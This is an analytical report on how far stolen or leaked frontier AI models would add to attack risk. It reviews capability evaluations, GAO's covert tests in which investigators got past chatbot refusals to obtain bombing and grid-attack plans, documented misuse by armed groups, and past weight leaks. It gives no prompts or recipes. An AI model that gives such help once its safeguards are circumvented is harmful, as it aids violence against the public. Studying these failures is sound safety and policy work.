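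In the third test, the drone had to reach its destination while someone blocked or falsified its satellite navigation signal. All the models in the table except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a clean signal. With interference, Kimi K3 typically ended more than 100 metres from the destination. Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal simply dropped out. No model succeeded at the hardest setting.

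Opus 5, which is on general sale, was the best model at guidance. Leaked access to a more secret model would not necessarily have helped here, since Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both did worse. A thief who copied the weights of Opus 5 would escape Anthropic's filters against weapons work and have a model far better at programming drones than Kimi K3. In the text test, however, the stolen model would hardly have been an improvement on Kimi K3.

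### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic thinks the drone results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had a fixed number of launches and worked alone, without the internet, ready-made software or a person to study the flight data. A motivated group would have all three. Anthropic adds that the weaker models mostly made mistakes that a human partner could help correct. It also says its staff have already found people using Claude for real work on weapons.

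This claim is reasonable for software in a simulator but less convincing for weapons, because a real drone has to work in real weather with real parts, and Anthropic says nothing substitutes for testing hardware. The simplified graphics made some of the task easier than it would be outdoors. They also made some of it harder, because a vehicle is easier to camouflage in a simulation and real drones can carry better cameras. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well a real drone would perform.

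Zhang's trial showed that people don't always improve a model's work, either. A partner who could spot the errors in flight software would already be a fairly good engineer and would need the model less.

The study has no control group and doesn't measure uplift directly, as Anthropic acknowledges. A person can also steer a drone by hand through its camera without new software. Materials and manufacturing remain obstacles. A small quadcopter that hits a parked car is a serious weapon against the people inside, but it carries too little for accuracy alone to make it a mass-casualty weapon.

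### Attacks on computer networks

Computer attacks need no materials, so a test can be much more realistic. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

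AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18 per cent of the time. But there is other evidence of a real improvement, because the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and the earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

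"Cooling Tower" has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, so an attack on one could in principle injure people. But three completed runs in a simulation are weak evidence about a real plant, where operators watch the equipment and can intervene manually.

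Both simulations also leave out the defenders. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent. A model that would otherwise succeed 60 per cent of the time would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance of detection at each step, its success rate would fall to about 2 per cent.

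Even a 2 per cent success rate could be enough for a criminal who doesn't mind which company he breaks into, since attacking 100 similar networks would yield about two successes. A group that wants to interfere with one country's nuclear command doesn't have that choice of targets. It would also have to get into an isolated system first, and AISI's simulations start with the attacker already inside.

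In other respects, AISI's figures are probably too low. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. That many tokens would cost under $500 at the running cost RAND gave in 2024, so a group with stolen weights and suitable machines could afford to use more. OpenAI also accounts for extra computation in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It tests GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation for each answer, separately where the extra computation might change the risk.

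AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Newer models have kept improving on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

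Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these findings don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Until they do, a stolen frontier model could help attackers more with cyberattacks than with tasks where a free model is nearly as good.

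### From a test score to the chance of an attack

A model's score is the share of test tasks it gets right. The chance of an attack also depends on whether anyone tries, what they can obtain and who notices, and testing a model alone measures none of these. Even where the model does affect the outcome, its score can differ greatly from the chance of success.

Suppose a project depends on ten technical questions as hard as those in the virology test, and the group can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A model that gets 56 per cent of such questions right would answer all ten correctly about 0.3 per cent of the time. A model that gets 90 per cent right would do so about 35 per cent of the time. The second model's score is less than two-thirds higher, but it is more than a hundred times as likely to get all ten right. A modest improvement on a test can therefore matter a great deal, though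 it makes no difference if the group never gets the material it needs.

Real projects are more forgiving than these tests in that a group can notice that an experiment has failed and ask again. But the group also has to word its own questions clearly and gather the necessary information, which a test provides. Anthropic gives less weight to high scores partly for this reason. In its experience, models do worse in real use than on well-defined tests, and getting their best scientific work takes expertise in both the science and the model.

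Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 and known chemical or biological weapons as "low but still not negligible", and doesn't convert its scores into a probability. Its judgement of the risk relies on the company's filters and access controls.

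## Government and independent tests of chatbot safeguards

Several organisations have tested whether safeguards stop public chatbots from helping someone plan an attack. A tester opens an account, poses as an attacker and sees how much help the model gives. The safeguards are on during these tests, so the results show what a plotter can already get without a leaked or stolen model.

### Four chatbots, four plans

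The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran such a test in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO took the four most used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies did not know about the test. To avoid helping imitators, GAO has not revealed its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

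All four chatbots refused some requests at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time, and each chatbot gave them an attack plan in under 12 hours of testing. Two of the plans were for bombings, and each named a building in a major city and an exact date and time. The other two, one involving a drone and the other firearms, named particular substations in the power grid.

GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that investigators showed the instructions for a bomb to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the bomb would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Other experts said the grid attacks would have an effect.

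GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were wrong, and some answers did not account for physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The wrong date must have come from one of the bombing plans, because only those included exact dates. Kevin Walsh's statement that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations" may therefore be true of their instructions for the device, but not of all their dates.

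The commander's judgement is the most worrying finding, because many amateurs fail to make a bomb that works. But he was judging written instructions. GAO did not test every instruction, and it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. As Kevin Walsh put it, the AI can't go to the store for you. Someone would still have had to buy the materials and build the device without having an accident or attracting police attention.

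It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these sources. GAO replied that its methodology gave more detail and that ChatGPT had in the end supplied information usable in an attack, which can be true even if OpenAI's complaint is too. Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" within 12 hours. That claim goes beyond what the test showed, since a terrorist might lack the investigators' experience, and GAO cautioned that the time would vary with the user.

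### Hundreds of refusals and a few failures

The companies replied that their products had improved since the test, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and the companies had newer models by November.

OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. It reviewed 325 responses from the test and gave the same prompts to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often and gave safer answers. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses broke its policies, and GPT-6 Astra refused all three of those prompts, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

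This is some evidence of progress, but weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI ran the check itself. More importantly, the investigators had developed those prompts against the old model, changing their approach when it refused. Someone trying to misuse GPT-6 Astra would adapt their prompts to that model. A fair test would give new investigators the new model and as much time as the original investigators had.

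The models' age also matters less because, if models from that spring already knew enough to plan a bombing, newer ones presumably do too. The risk then depends largely on whether safeguards have improved faster than people's ways around them. Between August and December 2025, analysts at the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that advises state and local governments, tried one method of getting past safeguards on three popular chatbots. *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) reports that all three gave detailed information on every topic tested, including explosives and attacks on infrastructure. The analysts concluded, with moderate confidence, that developers were unlikely to make models much safer while keeping them fully useful for legitimate work.

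A safeguard that works nearly every time can still fail against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI counted three bad responses in 325, a failure rate of about 0.9 per cent. If each request had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who made 325 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 28 per cent. Real requests are not independent, because people learn from each refusal, so a persistent user's chances are probably higher than these figures.

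The companies should also have noticed so many refusals. One told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts from a single tester had led to refusals. Yet only one company suspended an investigator's account, and it did so after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it considers paid American accounts like GAO's less risky than free or foreign ones, although an attacker in the United States can also pay for an account.

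Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers. This is sensible, but the later layers must stop the user before he gets what he wants. The same is true after an access leak, and GAO's experience suggests that an operator might act too late.

### How other tests compare

GAO's investigators obtained plans from all four chatbots, which is a striking result but rests on a small number of trials. Investigators who normally succeed only half the time would still succeed four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results should not be used to rank the chatbots, which faced different scenarios.

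Broader tests give a better idea of how models differ. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies keep terrorists off their services, benchmarked 27 models, and about a third gave helpful answers. The proportion matters less to a plotter than having several models to choose from, because a plotter refused by the strictest model can turn to a more permissive one. For a simple attack, that model could probably provide enough information.

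In late 2025 the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Eight of the chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

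GAO still got an attack plan from Claude a few months later. The two results are compatible, because a model can refuse most teenagers who ask about violence and still answer an adult who spends hours trying to get past its refusals. Safeguards that stop the teenagers are worth having, since many attackers are impulsive or young, but they offer less protection against an organised group that can keep trying.

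### No comparison with a search engine

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. Nobody in the test planned the same attacks without a chatbot, so the result can't show uplift. The objection is correct, although Anthropic had an interest in making it because its product had just helped plan an attack. In Amazon's trial, expert-level advice on nuclear plots did not lead to better plans, so a viable plan from a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot improved it.

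The Center for Internet Security accepts that its analysts could probably have found the same information through ordinary research. GAO likewise says in its report summary that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

GAO measured the hours that planning took with chatbots but not the weeks or months it would take without them, so the central claim of its summary has no measured comparison to support it. When Anthropic raised the point, the agency agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The comparison would not have been difficult. A second team could have planned the same attacks with a search engine, and the same experts could have graded both sets of plans without knowing which was which.

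Even so, GAO is probably right that the chatbots saved time. Anthropic found a large time saving in its own study of targeting and treated it as a danger, so it can't easily dismiss the same argument from GAO about bombings.

Faster planning helps most with attacks that are already quick to prepare. Suppose AI cuts planning from three weeks to one day. An attack that needs another two weeks of buying and building would then take 15 days instead of 35, while a biological project with two years of laboratory work would become only about 3 per cent shorter.

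The time is also saved during planning, when police have the least to notice, since reading at home attracts less attention than buying unusual supplies. Faster planning may matter more because it keeps going people who would otherwise have lost interest, but an audit by professional investigators can't measure that effect because they were paid to finish.

The covert test also cannot show whether violent people have become more capable. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had separately asked GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks. The Bulgarian article *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* says GAO mentions reports that AI helped with an explosive device used at a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and with planning a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026.

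### What a leak would add

None of GAO's plans involved a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, and the two grid plans were not meant to kill anyone. The test therefore provides little direct evidence about the attacks people fear most from a leaked model. It is more informative about conventional attacks, where a leak would probably add little because a plotter who can get a plan from a public chatbot in under 12 hours has little reason to steal a secret model.

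A leak matters most when the model could give a lot of useful help beyond what people can find elsewhere and the public version's safeguards block most of that help. Multiplying the amount of extra help by the share blocked gives a rough estimate of what the leak adds. To use invented numbers, suppose a model could give 2 points of extra help with a bombing and safeguards block a tenth of it. Removing the safeguards then adds 0.2 points. If the model could give 10 points of extra help with a biological weapon and safeguards block nine-tenths of it, removing them adds 9 points.

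Safeguards can be much stricter for biology than for conventional attacks. Anthropic could block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, but no company could do the same with questions about maps, public events or vehicle hire. Someone planning a bombing can ask many questions that look like anyone else's, and Kevin Walsh thinks current technology can't work out the motive behind a question.

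These audits did not test the stricter safeguards against a determined attacker, so it is less certain that the safeguards hold. Anthropic's nuclear filter did well in the company's own test, but most novices in Zhang's biology trial had little trouble with the safeguards on 2025 models. If the filters on current models are equally weak, a leak would add less danger than the example suggests, because much of that danger would already exist without one.

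In April 2026, members of Congress saw a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed. These models were closer to what a thief with a copy of the weights would have than those in GAO's test. But the demonstration also had no control group, and a patient person might be able to find the same alarming answers in a library.

For a conventional attack, the main advantage of a stolen model would be privacy. GAO's investigators set off safeguards on every chatbot they used and left a record of their requests on the companies' servers. A group running its own copy would leave no such record, but it could get the same privacy from a publicly available open-weight model.

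## How armed groups and plotters have used AI

GAO's investigators pretended to plan attacks. Evidence about people who may have intended real attacks comes from companies' records of their own users, interviews with former fighters, and police investigations. It shows people using AI for help with conventional weapons, tactics and planning. Nobody has publicly attributed a nuclear or biological mass-casualty attack to AI.

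### Weapons work in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed company account. It covers operations its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the operations concerned conventional weapons.

| Place | Who used Claude, in Anthropic's view | Purpose | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
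| Northern Yemen | A cell with three weapons programmes | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One field test, which apparently failed |
| Russia | A small freelance team | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Someone linked to a defence manufacturer | A proposal for a weapon against torpedoes | More than 200 pages, and parts of the software |
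| China | A military researcher | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario |
| Russia | A procurement manager at a design bureau | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Several orders, one apparently already shipped |
| China | A defence intelligence writer | Briefings on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Reports for senior officials |

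Most of this work served governments or their suppliers. The Russian freelancers said they had state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. The Yemeni cell is the closest case to what people fear from leaked models. Anthropic does not name the group behind the cell, but Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, considers it clear from the context that it was the Houthis. The Houthis are backed by Iran, control much of northern Yemen and already had missiles, so they are more like a small state than like Aum Shinrikyo.

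The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell used them to work on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

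Within hours of the failed rocket test, the cell went back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Unlike Aum, the cell could get an outside opinion without approaching a person. It is not publicly known whether Claude identified the right cause.

According to Anthropic, the people developing weapons already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude therefore saved them programming work rather than teaching a novice to build a missile. That help could still be valuable to a group that has rockets but few software engineers.

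Anthropic's filters blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The company banned the accounts it linked to the cell and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. It also launched new filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. But by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude or an internet connection.

Such work is hard to find because it can look like ordinary use. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to the Russian drone team had been used only for normal freelance jobs. The procurement manager mostly asked for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, all of which an honest buyer could also have requested.

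All the weapons and biology cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. None involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class, which appeared only in one case of distillation, where a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. The general public couldn't use Mythos, and Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, with strict filters on biology, so their absence doesn't show that people with bad intentions had no use for them. The stronger models may also have little advantage for weapons software, since Opus 5 beat both Mythos models in Anthropic's drone guidance test.

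### Biological research with an unclear purpose

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Under the proposal, a military research institute would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such research can also help with vaccines, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon.

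Another scientist, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical.

The filters did not stop the other three projects. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The other two projects were on venoms and toxins and had largely medical aims. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filters mostly let this more advanced research through.

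All five users hid their location or identity. They were in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, so they had a reason to hide even if their research was harmless. It is harder to explain why the scientist in one of the toxin cases told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes further than Anthropic's own evidence. The company also looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

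None of the five cases resembles a terrorist plot. The people involved had scientific training, and several had state support or access to a laboratory, all of which violent groups have usually lacked. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can make up for missing skill, and better evidence about how well a company can control access. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, its operator was back within days. The operator also arranged for other companies' models to handle the requests that Claude would refuse.

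### What former Boko Haram members describe

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, what they did with the answers AI gave them. AI companies rarely learn this, even though they can read their users' questions. Juelich's report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, is based on 57 interviews with 27 former members and covers both of the movement's rival factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State.

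The former members said that the factions had used AI since 2023, and named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said the factions used AI before attacks to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones, make bombs more powerful and plan raids. The factions also asked it for tactical advice during the fighting, and afterwards asked what had gone wrong.

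One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, but later learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. When the army dug trenches around its bases to stop motorcycle attacks, the fighters got advice from a chatbot on how to cross them, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*.

Foreign trainers, some with links to the Islamic State, reportedly supplied laptops and paid subscriptions and held repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions then reportedly set up units to put questions to the chatbots and pass on the answers. According to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, a former commander described one unit with 23 members that worked in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters reportedly could not generally use the tools themselves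 and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

If this is accurate, Boko Haram has dealt with a problem that hurt Aum, whose leaders ignored their own chemist because he ranked too low. Commanders are more likely to listen to a unit that reports to them, and a unit also preserves the group's knowledge of AI when one member dies or leaves.

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, which reviewed all 93 pages of Juelich's report, found that many of the central claims could not be independently verified. The report contains no forensic evidence or records from the AI companies, and Juelich acknowledges these limits. She recorded what former members believed AI did for them and did not measure how much it improved the group's attacks. She also does not claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out.

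The members' belief in AI makes them less reliable judges of how much it helped them. "We believe it knows everything," one of them told Juelich, and someone who thinks so may credit a chatbot with successes that had other causes, such as help from the foreign trainers. Jihadist networks have long passed on weapons skills and tactics through the same contacts, so a bigger bomb after a training course might be due more to the trainer than to the chatbot. An experienced commander could also have advised the group to send fewer men.

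There are still good reasons to take the interviews seriously. The two factions are rivals and learned about AI from different contacts, yet their former members gave similar accounts. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her win people's trust. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. The AI companies could check some of the claims against their records, because the former members named the products and gave approximate dates.

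These accounts also describe older models and safeguards, because Juelich did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 with people who had already left. Today's filters might stop more of the requests, but current models would give better answers to those that got through.

Even if AI helped the insurgents only slightly, many more people could die. Premium Times reports more than 35,000 deaths in the insurgency over 17 years, or about 2,000 a year. If AI made the conflict 5 per cent deadlier than that average, roughly 100 more people would die each year, all killed by ordinary weapons.

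Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday reports that the group's use of AI remains conventional. Juelich similarly writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the known cases have not reached the catastrophes that AI companies and security officials warn about.

### Plots in Europe and North America

In Western countries, most of the known cases involve individuals or very small groups. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases from Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from 28 October 2026, refers to "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots that involved generative AI, which is consistent with the twelve violent plots that the researchers analysed.

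The ICCT's twelve cases are a small share of all plots. The European Union alone had 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including those that failed or that police stopped, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). The attacks killed six people in total, and none was a major mass-casualty attack. The twelve cases cover two continents and almost two years, but equal only about a quarter of the EU's total for that one year. Either most plotters did not use a chatbot, or nobody has reported that they did.

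Small Wars Journal (2025) has its own database of plots from 2025 and divides the uses of AI into learning, picturing the attack and refining tactics. Plotters used AI to learn about topics ranging from avoiding detection to making explosives. DW quotes an analysis by the publication Militant Wire that found a "notable rise" in such cases that year.

The number of known plots involving AI would have risen somewhat even if AI were no help to attackers, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and some of them are violent. Police also have more reason than before to look for chatbot conversations on a suspect's phone. A count of plots in which someone used AI is therefore a poor guide to how many plots AI made more dangerous. A better guide is what the chatbot contributed to each plot, which in the best-known cases was modest or unclear.

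On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online and warned him against illegal activity. The soldier served in the special forces, so he was not a typical novice. ChatGPT probably saved him some searching, but no public evidence shows that he needed it.

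AI's role in the February 2026 mass shooting in British Columbia is less clear. GAO mentions reports that AI helped with the planning. OpenAI has said that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, but did not alert the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan. The ban shows that a company can spot a dangerous user and close the account without preventing an attack, but it does not establish that any of ChatGPT's answers made the shooting easier or deadlier.

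Courts have not yet ruled on other cases. In May 2026, French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that investigators said he had used AI in planning it. In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning". They have released few details.

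### Which cases come to light

Anthropic can detect misuse only of Claude, and it catches only some of that. It also chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so the six weapons cases and five biology cases do not show how common either kind of misuse is. One of the Chinese weapons developers used Claude alongside another model that he ran on his own network. A group that used only models run this way would not appear in any company's records.

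Interviews have a different bias, because Juelich could talk only to people who had survived, left the group and agreed to speak. Active members, or a cell that kept its AI use secret from the rest of the group, might have given her a different account.

Collections of AI-assisted plots include only those that police found and then said involved AI. Careless plotters are easier to catch, and chatbot conversations can help convict them. Suppose 100 plotters use AI, half inept and half skilled, and police catch 80 per cent of the inept ones and 20 per cent of the skilled ones. The known cases would be 40 inept plotters and 10 skilled ones. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that four in five plotters who used AI were inept, when the true share was half.

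Successful attacks are much harder to miss, although the attacker's use of AI may stay hidden. Nobody could overlook a nuclear explosion. A large biological attack would probably attract attention too, but Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. The public can therefore be fairly confident that no large attack of this kind has taken place, but much less confident that nobody is preparing one.

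Biological and nuclear weapons projects are slow, and models that outperform virologists have existed only since 2025. A group that started a serious project with their help might not have finished it yet.

Such attacks were also extremely rare before chatbots, so two years without one are weak evidence about AI's effect. If the yearly chance of an attack had been 1 per cent, the chance of two years without one would be about 98 per cent. If AI had doubled that yearly chance, the figure would still be about 96 per cent.

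### Why AI has mostly helped with conventional attacks

The groups in these cases mostly used AI to get more out of what they already had. The Yemeni cell had rockets, and Boko Haram had explosives, captured weapons and thousands of potential targets. AI did not help a violent group overcome a lack of fissile material or of a dangerous strain in any known case.

Broekaret and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State, cite a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that helps explain this. Cronin argues that violent groups typically adopt technology that is cheap, portable, simple to use and available in shops. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, for example, scouted the area with smart glasses but killed people with a truck. Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, a chatbot subscription fits this description well.

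Graig Klein similarly calls AI a "force multiplier", more likely to improve a group's existing methods than to produce new kinds of weapon. Juelich accepts that individual gains may be small but warns that they can add up to something new. For example, former members told her that AI played an important part in teaching the group to arm drones.

Her warning is convincing for drones, because anyone can buy the parts and the group mainly needed to know how to use them. It doesn't apply to a nuclear explosive, which requires fissile material as well as knowledge. The cases so far don't show how much a good adviser would matter in biology, because the people who sought help with dangerous research were already scientists.

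Some official statements go beyond this evidence. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has compared terrorists' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons", according to NDTV. American intelligence officials quoted in the same report describe much more ordinary uses, such as help with 3D-printed weapon parts.

A stolen model would help some groups much more than others with conventional attacks. The Yemeni cell would have gained a good deal, because Anthropic's filters blocked many of its requests and the company's investigators eventually found the cell. Boko Haram would probably have gained less, because its former members described refusals as manageable and the group could choose among six chatbots. Its AI units could have used a stolen password to access a model, but a solar-powered room is unlikely to hold the computers needed to run a frontier model's weights.

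## Leaks of AI models that have happened

No violent group is publicly known to have used a leaked model. In the best-documented cases, model weights leaked from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, and outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission in 2026. Nobody is known to have broken into the developer's own systems in any of these cases. The models seem to have leaked through people or companies the developer trusted.

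### LLaMA and the Mistral model

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta has not publicly said who leaked the weights, but the most likely source is someone whose application it had approved.

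Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept giving researchers access. In June, two US senators wrote to its chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk of misuse. By then, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The largest LLaMA model roughly matched the best models that Google had described in 2022, but OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse harmful requests, because it intended the model for research, so users had no such training to remove.

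In the second leak, in late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like the commercial models of the French company Mistral. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

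The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace who leaked a file but can't bring the file back. Mistral didn't try to recover the file. Mensch only suggested that the person who posted the model might credit the company.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations got access for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and a person familiar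 with the matter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in partly through that person's access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

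The group had access to the model for at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story. VKTR later noted that Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether its access had been cut off or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic's statement suggests that it may have learned of the leak from a journalist rather than from its own logs.

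The members collect information about unreleased models as a hobby. One told Bloomberg that they were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", as quoted by Information Security Buzz. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that it claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Both claims rest largely on what the group told Bloomberg, though Anthropic or its vendor might be able to check them against the logs.

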